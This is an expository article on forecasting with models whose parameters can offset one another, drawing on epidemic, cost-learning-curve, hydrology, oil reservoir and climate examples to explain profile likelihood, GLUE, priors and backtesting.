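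This is good evidence that loose parameters alone are no reason to reject a forecast, though weaker evidence that such forecasts are usually reliable. The survey of 17 models shows that loose parameters are common, but the detailed comparison of predictions covers only one of those models. Gutenkunst and colleagues also set aside errors in the equations, and they see little value in a prediction from the best-fitting setting alone.

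Predictions from sloppy models can fail when conditions change, for two reasons. A flat direction may start to affect the predictions, as when driver A stops, or the model may lack a mechanism that matters only under the new conditions. White, Tolman and colleagues (2016), in *The Limitations of Model-Based Experimental Design and Parameter Estimation in Sloppy Systems*, point out that the relevant mechanisms vary between experiments, so a detail the model omits can become important in a new one. Trying every parameter setting that fits well reveals the first problem but not the second, because the mechanism is missing from the model at every setting.

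### Profile the forecast itself

For forecasts that depend on the parameters in a strongly nonlinear way, Kreutz, Raue and Timmer (2011), in *Likelihood based observability analysis and confidence intervals for predictions of dynamic models*, use a prediction profile likelihood. It works like the profile for a single parameter, except that the modeller fixes the forecast. They choose a possible value, such as 1,000 cases on day 30, and find the best fit among all the settings that produce it. Repeating this for other values gives

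PPL(*z*) = max log *L*(θ), over all θ whose forecast is *z*,

where *L*(θ) is the likelihood of the past data under setting θ. The cut-off for an approximate 95 per cent interval is the same as for a single parameter.

The profile for the growth rate after people halve their contacts is flat below 0.1 and ends at 0.1, because a higher growth rate would require a negative recovery rate. The early cases therefore set an upper limit on the forecast but no lower limit.

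Kreutz and colleagues show how the same thing can happen in a chemical reaction that turns substance A into B, and B into C. They simulated measurements of C alone, each with an error equal to a tenth of the initial amount of A. With 11 measurements between times 0 and 100, the profiles gave finite intervals for A and B as well. When the 11 measurements were taken between times 0 and 20, C was still rising, so the data did not determine the total amount of material, and the intervals for A and B had no upper limit.

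Many optimisers cannot easily keep a forecast exactly fixed. The modeller can instead add the chosen value to the data as an imaginary observation with a small error, refit the model as usual, and then subtract that observation's contribution from the misfit. This gives a point on the profile at the value the refitted model forecasts.

The modeller has to choose the forecast quantity, the statistical model of the errors, the confidence level and any limits on the parameters. Each profile covers one quantity at one date, so a weekly forecast for a year needs 52 profiles. Even if each interval has a 95 per cent chance of containing the true value for its week, the chance that all 52 contain their true values may be much lower.

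In a backtest, the interval must also allow for error in the held-out measurement. If the forecast has a standard error of 3, the measurement has one of 4, and the two errors are independent, the difference between forecast and measurement has a standard error of 5. A forecast has therefore not necessarily failed when the observation falls outside the interval for the true value.

### Keep every setting that fits acceptably

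A modeller can also try many settings and keep all those that fit well enough, instead of searching for the limits of the forecast. Beven and Binley (1992), in *The future of distributed models*, developed this approach for models of river catchments and called it generalized likelihood uncertainty estimation, or GLUE. They allowed that different sets of parameter values may be equally likely to simulate a catchment correctly. Hydrologists call this equifinality, and Beven (2005) argued that they should accept it instead of searching for a single best set.

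The modeller typically draws thousands of settings from chosen ranges, runs the model with each, and scores how well each run matches the past. They discard the settings that score below a threshold and weight the rest by their scores. The weighted spread of the remaining forecasts gives the uncertainty range. Forecasters do something similar when they discard simulations of AI progress that conflict with newer evidence.

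The dispute over GLUE is about the score. It can be a formal likelihood, but hydrologists often use an informal measure such as the Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency, which is 1 minus the ratio of the squared errors to the squared deviations of the observations from their mean. *Appraisal of the Generalized Likelihood Uncertainty Estimation (GLUE) Method* tests GLUE on a linear rainfall model whose uncertainty can be calculated exactly, and concludes that the method generally fails to produce credible ranges.

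The informal and formal approaches can give very different ranges. Suppose a modeller estimates a river's constant level from independent readings, each with a standard error of 1. If the modeller keeps every value whose mean squared error is within 10 per cent of the lowest, the accepted range is about ±0.32, however many readings there are. The formal 95 per cent interval is ±0.20 with 100 readings and ±0.02 with 10,000. Judged against the formal interval, the informal range leaves most of the information in a long record unused.

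The case for informal scores is that real errors are rarely independent. If the gauge always reads 0.3 too high, the formal interval from 10,000 readings will almost certainly miss the true level, while the informal range will probably include it. Beven and Binley (2014), in *GLUE*, defend the method with similar hydrological arguments about errors in models and data. Smith, Beven and Tawn (2008), in *Informal likelihood measures in model assessment*, try to give informal scores a place within Bayesian statistics. But in the gauge example, the informal range includes the true level only because the 10 per cent threshold happens to be loose enough. A 5 per cent threshold would give a range of ±0.22, which would also miss the true level.

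A range from GLUE can therefore show that well-fitting settings disagree, but its percentages are not ordinary probabilities unless the score is a proper likelihood. The threshold is easier to defend if it comes from evidence about the data. *UPH Problem 20* (Beven, Page and colleagues, 2024) bases its "limits of acceptability" on evidence of uncertainty in the share of each storm's rain that runs off into the river. A model fails the test if no setting keeps it within such limits.

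### Average the forecasts using a prior

In full Bayesian prediction, the modeller averages the forecasts from all settings, weighting each by its posterior probability:

*p*(*z* | data) = ∫ *p*(*z* | θ) *p*(θ | data) dθ.

A Bayesian analysis gives a probability for every outcome, which neither a profile likelihood nor an informal GLUE score provides. The posterior is proportional to the prior multiplied by the likelihood, so the prior alone determines the relative weights of parameter values along any direction where the likelihood is constant.

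Suppose the early cases fix *b* − *g* at 0.2 and the modeller wants the probability that halving contacts will make the outbreak shrink. It will shrink if *g* is above 0.2, which means an average infectious period of less than five days. Assume that every value of *b* between 0 and 1 is equally likely beforehand, and consider two priors for *g*:

| Prior | Probability that the outbreak shrinks |
|---|---|
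| All recovery rates from 0.05 to 0.8 a day are equally likely | 80% |
| All infectious periods from 1.25 to 20 days are equally likely | 20% |

Both priors cover the same diseases, and both could seem neutral. More early case counts would not bring the two answers closer. A modeller using this method should therefore report the forecast under several reasonable priors, especially when the profile is flat.

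Kreutz and colleagues accept that a Bayesian calculation may perform better than a profile if good prior information exists for all the parameters. But they argue that cell biologists rarely have such information, and that sampling becomes very difficult when the data leave some parameters unrestricted.

### Hidden infections in COVID-19 models

Gallo and colleagues tested the usual ways of fitting an unidentifiable epidemic model. They simulated an epidemic with asymptomatic carriers, so they knew the true number of carriers, and then fitted the same model to the visible cases and recoveries. They ran a least-squares fit 500 times from random starting points and kept the 65 runs with an error below 2.5 per cent. They also ran a Bayesian analysis with uniform priors.

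Both methods matched the visible curves well, but the least-squares fits, on average, substantially overestimated the asymptomatic infections, and the Bayesian analysis substantially underestimated them. This is probably because the least-squares starting points and the Bayesian priors favoured different parts of the flat direction. The fit from either method alone would not have revealed the error.

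They then fitted a larger model to official data from the Italian outbreak. It divides the population into nine groups, but the data cover only four: people isolating at home, hospital patients, detected recoveries and deaths. Undetected infections are among the five unmeasured groups. Of another 500 runs, 40 matched the data with an error below 1.4 per cent. Across these 40 runs, the curves for the measured groups were nearly the same, but those for the unmeasured groups varied widely.

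In a more detailed example from an earlier version of the paper, Gallo and colleagues fitted the Italian data twice, allowing different ranges of parameter values each time. The two fits matched the data equally well. In the first, 12 per cent of newly infected people had no symptoms, and the number of undetected asymptomatic carriers stayed close to zero. In the second, the share was 45 per cent, and the number of undetected asymptomatic carriers peaked at 25,343 on day 26. Isolating people with symptoms could work much better in the first case than in the second.

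The 40 fits show that the official data were compatible with very different hidden epidemics. Any forecast of later months would have had to start from one of these epidemics. The proportion of fits that agree on an outcome is not its probability, because the fits are not a random sample of the possibilities.

### When a parameter absorbs the model's faults

The variance formula, the profile and the Bayesian average all assume that some setting of the model's parameters is correct. If none is, fitting moves the parameters to compensate for whatever the model leaves out. Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan (2014) demonstrate this with an invented "simple machine" that turns effort *x* into work *y*. The model is *y* = β*x*, where β is the machine's efficiency without friction and has a true value of 0.65. Friction takes a growing share of the work as effort rises, so the actual output is 0.65*x* /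 (1 + 0.05*x*).

O’Hagan (2015), in *Inverting an Imperfect Model*, fitted the straight line to noisy observations at efforts between 0.1 and 4:

| Observations | Estimate of β | Standard error | Distance from 0.65, in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.562 | 0.029 | 3.0 |
| 31 | 0.570 | 0.017 | 4.7 |
| 91 | 0.571 | 0.012 | 6.6 |

The estimate is too low because a shallower line partly makes up for the missing friction. Extra data reduce the estimate's uncertainty but do not bring it much closer to the true value. With unlimited data, the estimate would be 0.565.

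The trade-off's effect on a forecast depends on what changes. At an effort of 6, the line fitted to 91 observations predicts an output of 3.43, with a standard error of 0.07, but the actual output is 3.00. Using the true efficiency of 0.65 would make this forecast worse, since it predicts 0.65 × 6 = 3.90. But if engineers removed the friction, 3.90 would be exactly right and the fitted line's prediction would be 12 per cent too low.

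O'Hagan gives another example closer to ordinary forecasting. An object in a hot medium warms up, then cools as the medium cools. The model has roughly the right shape but the wrong equation for the cooling. When it is fitted to 91 observations from the first unit of time, the estimated time of the peak temperature is 5.00, with a standard error of 0.47. The true time is 2.24. Even when the observations extend to time 4, well past the peak, the estimate is 2.52, with a standard error of 0.04.

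Statisticians can add a discrepancy term δ(*x*) for the model's own error:

*y* = β*x* + δ(*x*) + measurement error.

A common choice for δ is a Gaussian process, a flexible random curve, here with mean zero. It predicts well within the range of the data but creates a new trade-off. For any β, some curve δ makes up the difference between β*x* and the actual output, so even perfect data cannot separate β from δ. *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Experiments and Extrapolation* (2026) still describes this as a weakness of the standard method.

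In the simple machine, the added term widened the uncertainty without correcting the estimate. *Physical Parameter Calibration* (2022) lists Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan's average estimates as 0.535 with 31 observations and 0.533 with 61, which are further from the true value of 0.65 than the estimates from the straight line alone. The averages rose to 0.641 and 0.638 when they added information about friction, namely that the discrepancy and its slope are zero at zero effort and that its slope is negative at efforts of 0.5 and 1.5.

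Less detailed information can also help. *Physical Parameter Calibration* uses a different method, which requires the discrepancy to average zero over a chosen range. The estimate was 0.574 when that range covered all efforts from 0.2 to 4, and 0.629 when it covered only efforts from 0.2 to 1, where friction matters least. However, O'Hagan points out that to forecast beyond the data, the modeller also needs to know how the discrepancy behaves there, which past observations cannot show.

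A modeller can see some signs of an absorbed fault without knowing the truth. One is an estimate at the edge of its allowed range, as in a teaching example in *Posterior Geometry and Identifiability in Multi-Response Bayesian Calibration* (2026). Another is an estimate that changes when the modeller fits different parts of the record. O'Hagan fitted efforts up to 2 and efforts from 2 to 6 separately. With 91 observations in each range, the estimates were 0.611 and 0.528, nearly four standard errors apart. With only 11 in each, they were 0.549 and 0.533, a difference well within the noise.

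## Choosing past data that can separate the parameters

When two parameter settings fit the past equally well but give different forecasts, a backtest can favour one only if it includes a period in which their predictions differ. Forecasters usually hold out the most recent years, which often contain no such period.

### Tests from many past dates

A rolling-origin test repeats a backtest from many successive past dates, called origins. At each origin, the forecaster fits the model to the earlier data, forecasts the later years and records the errors. This shows how quickly errors grow with the length of the forecast, and it reduces the influence of a single lucky year. The fit can use all the data before the origin or only a window of fixed length. A short window follows a changing trend faster but gives noisier estimates.

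Each fit should use the data as they stood at the forecast origin. Suppose officials had recorded 600 cases for a certain day by then, and late reports raised the count to 1,000. A backtest that uses 1,000 gives the model a better starting point than any forecaster had at the time. Revised data also tend to be less noisy, so they can make parameters look easier to separate than they were.

Even a careful rolling-origin test can't separate parameters that trade off if the drivers keep growing as before. In the two-driver example, capability grows tenfold a year from every origin, whether A grows fivefold and B twofold or the reverse. Real tests can have the same limitation. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of trend extrapolation, describes how Zhang and colleagues fitted exponential growth to processor transistor counts from 1970 to 2014. Their prediction intervals covered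 all the held-out observations up to 2018. This is good evidence that the trend continued for four more years, but any steadily growing cause would have produced the same result.

### How far apart the drivers must move

The variance inflation factor measures how much precision a modeller loses when two drivers move together. If their correlation in the data is *r*, the variance of each driver's estimated effect is

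1 / (1 − *r*²)

times what it would be if the drivers were uncorrelated. One driver accounts for a share *r*² of the variation in the other, so only the remaining 1 − *r*² helps to separate them. The factor is about 5 at a correlation of 0.9 and about 50 at 0.99, which makes the standard errors 2.3 and 7 times as large. To make up for a correlation of 0.99, the modeller would need about fifty times as many observations.

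A short divergence between two drivers may not be enough to separate their parameters. Suppose one driver is time and the logarithm of the other rises by the same amount each year for ten annual observations. The correlation is exactly 1, so the variance inflation factor is infinite, and it stays infinite for as long as this growth continues. If the second driver instead stays constant after the tenth observation, the factor falls to about 45 after two more observations and 11 after five.

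### Does cost fall with time or with production?

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, ran a large rolling-origin test in which two drivers moved together. They collected annual costs and production for 62 technologies, including beer, aluminium and transistors, over periods of 10 to 39 years. They wanted to know which of several proposed laws best predicts costs. Under a generalised form of Moore's law, the cost of a unit falls by a constant percentage each year. Under Wright's law, which comes from a 1936 study of aircraft, it falls by a constant percentage each time cumulative production doubles. If *y* is unit cost, *t* is time and *x* is cumulative production, the two laws are

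Moore: *y* = *B*e^(−*mt*)  Wright: *y* = *Bx*^(−*w*)

where *B*, *m* and *w* are constants to fit. Sahal pointed out in 1979 that the laws coincide when cumulative production grows exponentially. Putting *x* = *A*e^(*gt*) into Wright's law gives a cost that falls at the constant rate *wg*, which is Moore's law with *m* = *wg*.

At each origin, Nagy and colleagues refitted each law to all the earlier years and forecast the cost in the later ones. For the laws that depend on production, they used the actual production in those later years. They compared five laws using 37,745 forecast errors. Errors from neighbouring origins share most of their data, so they had to model the correlations between these errors.

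Each error is the square root of the difference between the base-10 logarithms of the actual and forecast costs. The error began at 0.16 to 0.19, depending on the law, and grew by 0.024 to 0.028 a year. With a starting value of 0.17 and growth of 0.025 a year, a typical forecast is wrong by a factor of about 1.5 after ten years and 2.8 after twenty. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, but those from Moore's law were almost as good. The technologies differed about ten times as much as the laws did.

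The laws performed so similarly because cumulative production grew roughly exponentially in almost every case. Solar panels illustrate what this leaves undecided. In data from Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, the logarithm of the panels' price fell by 0.121 a year while that of cumulative production rose by 0.318. Dividing the two gives 0.38, the same exponent that Lafond and colleagues found by fitting Wright's law directly. The laws then give these prices after ten more years, as a share of the starting price:

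| Growth of cumulative production | Moore's law | Wright's law |
|---|---|---|
| Continues at 0.318 a year | 30% | 30% |
| Doubles | 30% | 9% |
| Halves | 30% | 55% |
| Stops | 30% | 100% |

A government deciding whether to subsidise solar panels needs to know which column is right, but it cannot find out from a backtest on years of steady growth. Nagy and colleagues note that they could not separate the laws because their database had too few cases in which production did not grow exponentially.

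They also tried a model that included both time and cumulative production. It fitted the earlier data well, but its forecast errors were so large and inconsistent that they dropped it from the comparison. They attribute the errors to overfitting and to the difficulty of separating the two drivers. An invented example shows how that difficulty can spoil a forecast. Suppose the logarithm of cost really falls each year by 0.05 plus a quarter of the growth in cumulative production. With growth of 0.20, it falls by 0.10. In a model fitted to noisy data, the logarithm might instead rise by 0.30 a year with time and fall by twice the growth, which also gives a net fall of 0.10. If growth then increases to 0.25, the true fall is about 0.11 a year and the predicted fall is 0.20. After five years, the forecast cost is 35 per cent too low.

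A rolling-origin test can reveal a trade-off if the drivers diverge slightly during the test. But removing either driver would eliminate the large errors, so those errors don't show which driver matters.

### Why uneven growth helps

Lafond and colleagues repeated the comparison for 51 products, fitting only the five most recent annual changes at each origin. Wright's law again did only slightly better. They also worked out how the accuracy of its forecasts depends on the history of production. If Wright's law is correct, the variance of a forecast made τ years ahead is

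σ² × [τ + (τ²/*m*) × *r*_f² / (*s*² + *r*_p²)].

*m* is now the number of annual changes in the fit, and σ is the size of the random changes in cost. The average growth of cumulative production is *r*_p before the origin and *r*_f after it, and *s* is the standard deviation of that growth before the origin. The first term in the bracket comes from future random changes, and the second comes from not knowing the exponent exactly.

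For a ten-year forecast from five annual changes, the bracket takes these values:

| Growth before the origin | Growth continues at the same average | Growth doubles |
|---|---|---|
| Perfectly steady | 10 + 20 = 30 | 10 + 80 = 90 |
| Standard deviation equal to its average | 10 + 10 = 20 | 10 + 40 = 50 |

Uneven growth in the past makes both forecasts more precise, but it helps more when growth is about to speed up than when it is about to slow, because the forecast depends less on the exponent when growth slows. Cumulative production is usually smooth even when annual production is not, because each year adds only a small part of the total. For primary aluminium, the standard deviation of annual growth was 0.256 for production and 0.040 for cumulative production.

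### Wartime production

*Can stimulating demand drive costs down?* (Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, 2020) examines the Second World War, when production was far from a smooth exponential. American military orders rose steeply, levelled off and then fell. Ford's output of one armoured car peaked at 400 a month in September 1943 and had dropped sharply by the following spring, but the labour needed for each car kept falling.

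In peacetime, lower prices lead people to buy more, so a link between cost and production may partly reflect the effect of cost on production. This was less of a problem during the war because orders depended mainly on military needs.

The researchers used monthly records of labour per unit for 152 products or plants, unit costs at two dates for 523 products, and indices of contract prices. The variance inflation factors below follow from the correlations they report:

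| Data | Correlation between time and the logarithm of cumulative production | Variance inflation factor | Share of the cost fall due to the time trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour per unit | 0.81 | 2.9 | 33% |
| Unit costs | 0.59 | 1.5 | 60% |
| Contract prices | 0.86 | 3.8 | 54% |

In an earlier study of the chemical industry, all such correlations were above 0.9, which implies factors above 5. The factors are only a rough guide for labour and contract prices, because the shares in those rows come from month-to-month changes rather than levels.

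Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer conclude that time and cumulative production contributed roughly equally. The evidence is strongest for labour per unit. In the contract prices, the estimated effect of cumulative production fell by almost half and lost statistical significance when they added a time trend. It disappeared when they allowed each branch of the military its own trend. They also had no monthly data on research spending for each product. Research grew quickly during the war, so some of its effect may have been attributed to time or production.

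### Testing river models in a different climate

Hydrologists have a standard test that uses contrasting periods. Klemeš (1986), in *Operational testing of hydrological simulation models*, proposed a series of tests that become more demanding as the forecasting task gets harder. In his split-sample test, the modeller calibrates a river-flow model on one part of the record and tests it on another. For models that must forecast flows under new conditions, he recommended a differential split-sample test, in which the two parts differ in the same way as the present and the expected future. To forecast flows in a drier climate, for example, the modeller calibrates on wet years and tests on dry ones. Klemeš regarded even complete success as necessary but not sufficient for a model to be adequate.

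Suppose 860 mm of rain falls on a catchment (the land that drains into a river) each year, and 120 mm reaches the river. A model represents the 740 mm loss as a fixed amount plus a share of the rainfall. A fixed loss of 740 mm and a loss of 86 per cent of the rainfall fit equally well, as do many mixtures of the two. If rainfall drops by a tenth to 774 mm, the fixed loss leaves 34 mm for the river and the proportional loss leaves 108 mm. Testing the model on another decade with 860 mm of rain a year would not reveal this difference.

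*Crash testing hydrological models in contrasted climate conditions* (Coron, Andréassian and colleagues, 2012) reports such tests in 216 catchments in south-east Australia, where rainfall varies unusually widely. The team calibrated three models, with four, six and seven fitted parameters, on every ten-year period with enough data. They then tested each calibrated model on every other such period that did not overlap, which gave up to 156 tests per catchment. To isolate the effect of moving the parameters to a different period, they compared each test error with the error of the same model calibrated on the test period itself.

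Moving parameters between periods with similar rainfall typically raised the error by 18 to 20 per cent. When the calibration period was 15 per cent wetter than the test period, the increase was about 30 per cent for two of the models and 40 per cent for the third. Models calibrated in wetter decades predicted too much water in drier ones, and models calibrated in drier decades predicted too little in wetter ones. In most catchments, the bias in total flow was close to zero when rainfall was similar. It averaged about 20 per cent when rainfall differed by 10 to 20 per cent and potential evaporation by 1 to 2 per cent.

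The effect of the calibration period also varied between catchments with similar changes in climate. It was small for the Rose River but large for Pranjip Creek. *Symptoms of performance degradation during multi-annual drought* reports a similar problem in 155 Australian catchments, where five models overestimated flow during a 13-year dry period.

A differential test may reveal little if the periods are too similar. *Crash tests for hydrological models* (Andréassian and colleagues, 2009) tested one of the same models in 600 French catchments. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the model's median score was 0.80 in ordinary split-sample tests and 0.79 in differential ones. It fell to 0.55 when the parameters came from neighbouring catchments. The similar scores in the first two tests could mean that the model performs well under changes in climate, or that the French periods were too similar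 to test this. Modellers should therefore report how much the periods differed and compare that difference with the change they are forecasting.

#### What a failed test means

A model with adequate equations can also fail a differential test because the calibration data left its parameters undetermined. *Simulating runoff under changing climatic conditions* (Fowler, Peel and colleagues, 2016) tested five models in each of 86 Australian catchments, for 430 combinations. Under the more lenient of two standards, 282 combinations failed. The researchers then searched for parameter values that gave the best compromises between matching the dry period and matching the rest of the record. For 155 of the 282 failures, they found values that met the standard in both periods. Under the stricter standard, they found such values for 120 of 347 failures.

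These settings show that calibration on wetter years had picked the wrong setting from among several that fitted well. They don't count as successful forecasts, because the search used the dry period itself. A modeller can check whether calibration has picked the wrong setting by testing every setting that fits the calibration period acceptably, not just the best one. If some pass, the calibration data did not determine something the forecast depends on. If none pass, the equations or the data are probably at fault.

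### When the record has no useful contrast

If the drivers have always moved together, the forecaster can still learn more by scoring the model's components separately. Suppose the logarithm of cumulative production grows by 0.3 a year and Wright's exponent is 0.4, so the logarithm of cost falls by 0.12 a year. A model that assumes growth of 0.4 and an exponent of 0.3 predicts the same fall in cost, but scoring its production forecasts would reveal the error. Intermediate quantities, such as soil moisture in a river model, can also reveal offsetting errors. Climate scientists also score the causes of warming separately from the response to them.

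An independent measurement of one parameter can also resolve a trade-off, even if it is not very precise. In the two-driver example, measuring A's yearly growth as fivefold, give or take 10 per cent, would narrow the forecast time for a thousandfold gain after A stops to about 9 to 12 years. The modeller can instead leave the measurement out of the fit and use it as a test. But the measured quantity must be the same one the parameter represents. In the example of the simple machine with friction, using a laboratory measurement of the frictionless efficiency would have made the forecast at high effort worse.

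An experiment can create the contrast missing from the record by changing one driver and leaving the other alone. The modeller can calculate in advance how large the change must be. In the two-driver example, a one-month pause in A was too short for six measurements on each side to separate the two settings. With a six-month pause, the predicted rise in capability would be 41 per cent under one setting and 124 per cent under the other, a difference of about four standard errors with the same measurements.

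#### Compare the model with a simple trend

A model with several drivers should also beat a naive baseline, such as one that extends the average past change from the latest observation. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) tested a version of this baseline on 53 technologies and derived a formula for its expected errors. In its simplest form, the variance of the error is the variance of the annual changes multiplied by τ + τ²/*m*, where τ is the number of years forecast and *m* is the number of past annual changes used. For solar panels, the annual changes in the logarithm of price had a standard deviation of 0.153, so a five-year forecast from five annual changes has a standard error of 0.48, or a factor of about 1.6. If a more complicated model's forecast comes within a factor of 1.6 of the actual price, that is therefore not enough to show that its extra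 drivers help.

Comparing the model with the trend baseline is most informative in periods when the drivers stop moving together, because a model with the right drivers should then do better. Doing worse than the baseline in a steady period is a reason to doubt the model's short-term forecasts, but similar accuracy is little evidence of which drivers matter. Even a model that beats the baseline may be wrong in the same direction as the baseline. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* describes a 2021 study of six energy technologies that compared expert forecasts with models using Moore's and Wright's laws. All the methods tended to predict slower cost reductions than occurred.

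### Later knowledge and repeated attempts

A backtest can use information from after the forecast date even when the modeller leaves later outcomes out of the fit. Both comparisons of Moore's and Wright's laws used actual later production in the Wright's law forecasts, though a real forecaster would have had to predict it. This is reasonable for studying how cost responds to production, but it overstates the law's usefulness for ordinary forecasting. Lafond and colleagues also estimated each product's output before the start of its record from its average growth over the whole record, so the early tests used some information from later years. The estimate also set the first year's growth in cumulative production equal to the average, which made production look steadier and the two laws harder to tell apart.

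Leakage also limits the choice of test period for language models, because they may have learned past outcomes in training. Web searches can leak later information too, even when limited by date, because publishers may have updated old pages and later events can affect the search results. According to its article *Backtesting with LLMs*, the forecasting company FutureSearch tests its systems only on events after the training data end, which usually limits the tests to a few months. A test that short is unlikely to include a period in which the main drivers diverged. Owain Evans, an AI researcher, has proposed training language models only on data up to 2019, which would allow tests over several years.

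Repeated attempts can also make a test unreliable. Bailey and López de Prado argue, for investment strategies, that the best result from many backtests should be adjusted downward for the number tried. If twenty worthless models each have an independent 5 per cent chance of passing, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one passes. The problem is especially serious for differential tests, because a record may contain only one long drought or one collapse in production. A modeller who tries many settings on that period and keeps the best has used it for calibration. This may be the best use of the data, since it can determine a parameter that the rest of the record could not, but the modeller then needs another contrasting period for the test.

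## Fitted models that matched the past: oil reservoirs and climate

Petroleum engineers and climate scientists have both studied models whose parameters can offset one another and still match the past. In a simulated oil field, researchers know the true parameter values, so they can measure how far a well-matched model is from the truth. Climate scientists don't know the true values, but some of their projections are now old enough to compare with decades of later measurements.

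### An oil field with known parameters

Engineers infer the properties of an oil reservoir from what comes out of its wells. The main unknowns are the rock's porosity (the share of its volume that can hold fluid) and its permeability (how easily fluid flows through it). In a process called history matching, engineers adjust these in a simulation until it reproduces past production. They then use the simulation to forecast output or decide where to drill.

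In *Our calibrated model has poor predictive value* (2006), Carter, Ballester and colleagues at Imperial College question the assumption that a calibrated model can predict. They used a simple reservoir, a two-dimensional slice through layers of good and poor sand, cut by a fault. Its three unknown parameters were the permeabilities of the good and poor sand and the throw of the fault, which is how far the layers on one side have slipped down (Tavassoli, Carter and King, 2005, *An analysis of history matching errors*).

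Scientific American's *Why Economic Models Are Always Wrong* describes the experiment. Carter chose parameter values, treated the resulting simulation as the real field, and generated three years of production data from it. He then tried to recover the values from the data with standard fitting methods. Although the data were perfect and the equations were exact, many different sets of values matched the three years, and the calibrated model forecast later production very badly. Tiny flaws in the model or the data made the problem far worse.

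The group had reported similar results in *Errors in History Matching* (2004), which Wahab summarises in *Construction of the Midge History Match Model* (2010). Tavassoli, Carter and King generated a large number of settings and took one as the truth. They looked for the setting that best matched production and the one with the most accurate parameters. A good match to production did not guarantee accurate parameters or a good forecast.

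Trying more settings only partly solves the problem. *History matching with probabilistic emulators and active learning* (Garbuno-Inigo, DiazDelaO and Zuev, 2020) uses a stored set of 159,661 runs of the same reservoir model, each covering 36 months. A grid of that size would have only about 54 values for each of the three parameters. If the runs were spread evenly, only about one would match the true values of all three parameters to within 1 per cent of each parameter's range.

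Wahab, whom Carter supervised, tried a larger reservoir model with 25,200 cells, 18 regions and 72 adjustable parameters. He matched the first 4,000 days of simulated production and used days 4,000 to 10,000 as the test. In one region, he varied only the porosity and the permeability in one direction, and selected three settings that matched the first period very well:

| Setting | Porosity | Permeability, as a share of the true value |
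|---|---|---|
| Truth | 0.20 | 100% |
| First match | 0.15 | 75% |
| Second match | 0.21 | 48% |
| Third match | 0.22 | 45% |

Their forecasts of oil and water production differed from one another, although 70 of the 72 parameters were exactly right. The size of the parameter errors partly reflects which settings Wahab tried, because his list of 21 pairs for this region did not include the true pair.

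### Why an almost correct model can fail

Because of the fault, a nearly correct setting can match the past worse than one far from the truth. Suppose a reservoir has six 10-foot layers, with good sand in the first, third and fifth from the top. Fluid crosses the fault mainly where good sand touches good sand. If the true throw is 9 feet, each good layer overlaps its counterpart by 1 foot, giving 3 feet of contact in total.

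A throw of 9.5 feet, an error of 6 per cent, halves the contact from 3 feet to 1.5. With a throw of 33 feet, the top good layer on one side overlaps the lowest one on the other by 3 feet. Throws of 11.5, 28.5 and 47 feet also give 3 feet of contact. If production depends mainly on this contact, a fitting program will rank any of these wrong values above 9.5 feet. They are separate solutions, so following a flat direction away from one would not lead to the others. But they connect different layers, so water may later take a different path through the field.

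Timing can cause the same problem. Engineers often inject water to push oil towards the producing wells, and a well's water production rises sharply at breakthrough, when the injected water reaches it. Suppose breakthrough comes 30 months into a three-year record, and the well then produces 100 barrels of water a day. A nearly correct model that predicts breakthrough two months late is wrong by 100 barrels a day in each of those months, so its squared errors add up to 20,000. A worse model might get the date right but predict 20 barrels a day too few for the remaining six months. Its squared errors add up to only 2,400, so it would be the better fit by least squares, even if its error keeps growing after the record ends.

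If breakthrough happens after the record ends, the data may provide little information about its date. Tabassum Tinni, in *Forecasting errors from history matched reservoir models* (2020), studied this in simulated reservoirs whose permeability varied from place to place. Forecasts were generally good if breakthrough occurred within the matched period in both the true reservoir and the fitted one. A moderately bad match could also sometimes produce a good forecast, depending on how far ahead the forecast went.

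Carter told Scientific American that, as far as he could tell, any model that needs calibration would have the same problem. That claim is too broad, because Tabassum Tinni's results show that calibrated reservoir models can forecast well when the record includes the event that separates the settings. The dengue model described earlier also gave nearly the same reproduction number under two very different settings.

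Changing how the field operates makes the problem harder. Maschio (2016), in *Analysis of history matching and production forecast using a theoretical reservoir model*, found three groups of settings that matched a simulated field equally well. After he added a producing well in the middle of the field and increased the water injection, one group's forecasts of water production included the true outcome, another's differed from it considerably, and the third's differed completely.

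#### Keeping several matches

Like hydrologists who use GLUE, engineers can keep every setting that fits acceptably. Garbuno-Inigo and colleagues compute a score by dividing the gap between an observation and the model's prediction by the combined standard deviation of the measurement error, the model's own error and the error of any fast approximation used in place of the full simulation. They keep a setting if the score is 3 or less. Suppose a prediction is 30 barrels a day too high, and the standard deviations are 5 for measurement error and 12 for model error. The combined standard deviation is √(5² + 12²) = 13, so the score is 30/13 ≈ 2.3 and the engineer keeps the setting. Without the allowance for model error, the score would be 30/5 = 6 and the engineer would reject it.

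That allowance matters more as the record grows. JPT's *Bayesian-Style History Matching* (2016), an article in an oil industry journal, warns that fitting realistic but inaccurate models to large amounts of field data can make forecasts look too certain. Extra observations had a similar effect in the example of the machine with friction. If every setting is ruled out, the model itself probably needs to be improved, whereas an ordinary Bayesian fit would still divide all its probability among those settings.

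### Climate models that warm alike

In climate models, how strongly the planet responds to a disturbance trades off against how large the disturbance has been. Climate sensitivity is the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. Radiative forcing is the change in the Earth's energy balance caused by greenhouse gases and other outside influences, measured in watts per square metre. Aerosols, fine particles that come partly from burning fuel, mostly reflect sunlight and so offset some of the forcing from greenhouse gases.

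Kiehl (2007) compared nine full climate models and two simpler ones in *Twentieth century climate model response and climate sensitivity*. Most such models reproduced the century's warming reasonably well, although their climate sensitivities differed by at least a factor of two. Kiehl found that the more sensitive models used weaker total forcing from human activity, which also varied by about a factor of two. Much of that variation came from aerosols, whose forcing varied threefold. Modellers had good records of the main greenhouse gases but no standard data for aerosols, so groups could reasonably use different values.

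An energy balance shows how the trade-off works. If *F* is the forcing, *T* the warming so far, *S* the climate sensitivity and *Q* the rate at which the oceans absorb heat, then

*Q* = *F* − 3.7*T*/*S*.

The 3.7 is the forcing from a doubling of carbon dioxide. The last term is the extra heat the warmer planet loses to space. Knutti (2008), in *Why are climate models reproducing the observed global surface warming so well?*, uses an observed warming of 0.7 °C and an ocean heat uptake of 0.7 watts per square metre. These give *F* = 0.7 + 2.59/*S*, so a higher sensitivity requires a weaker forcing.

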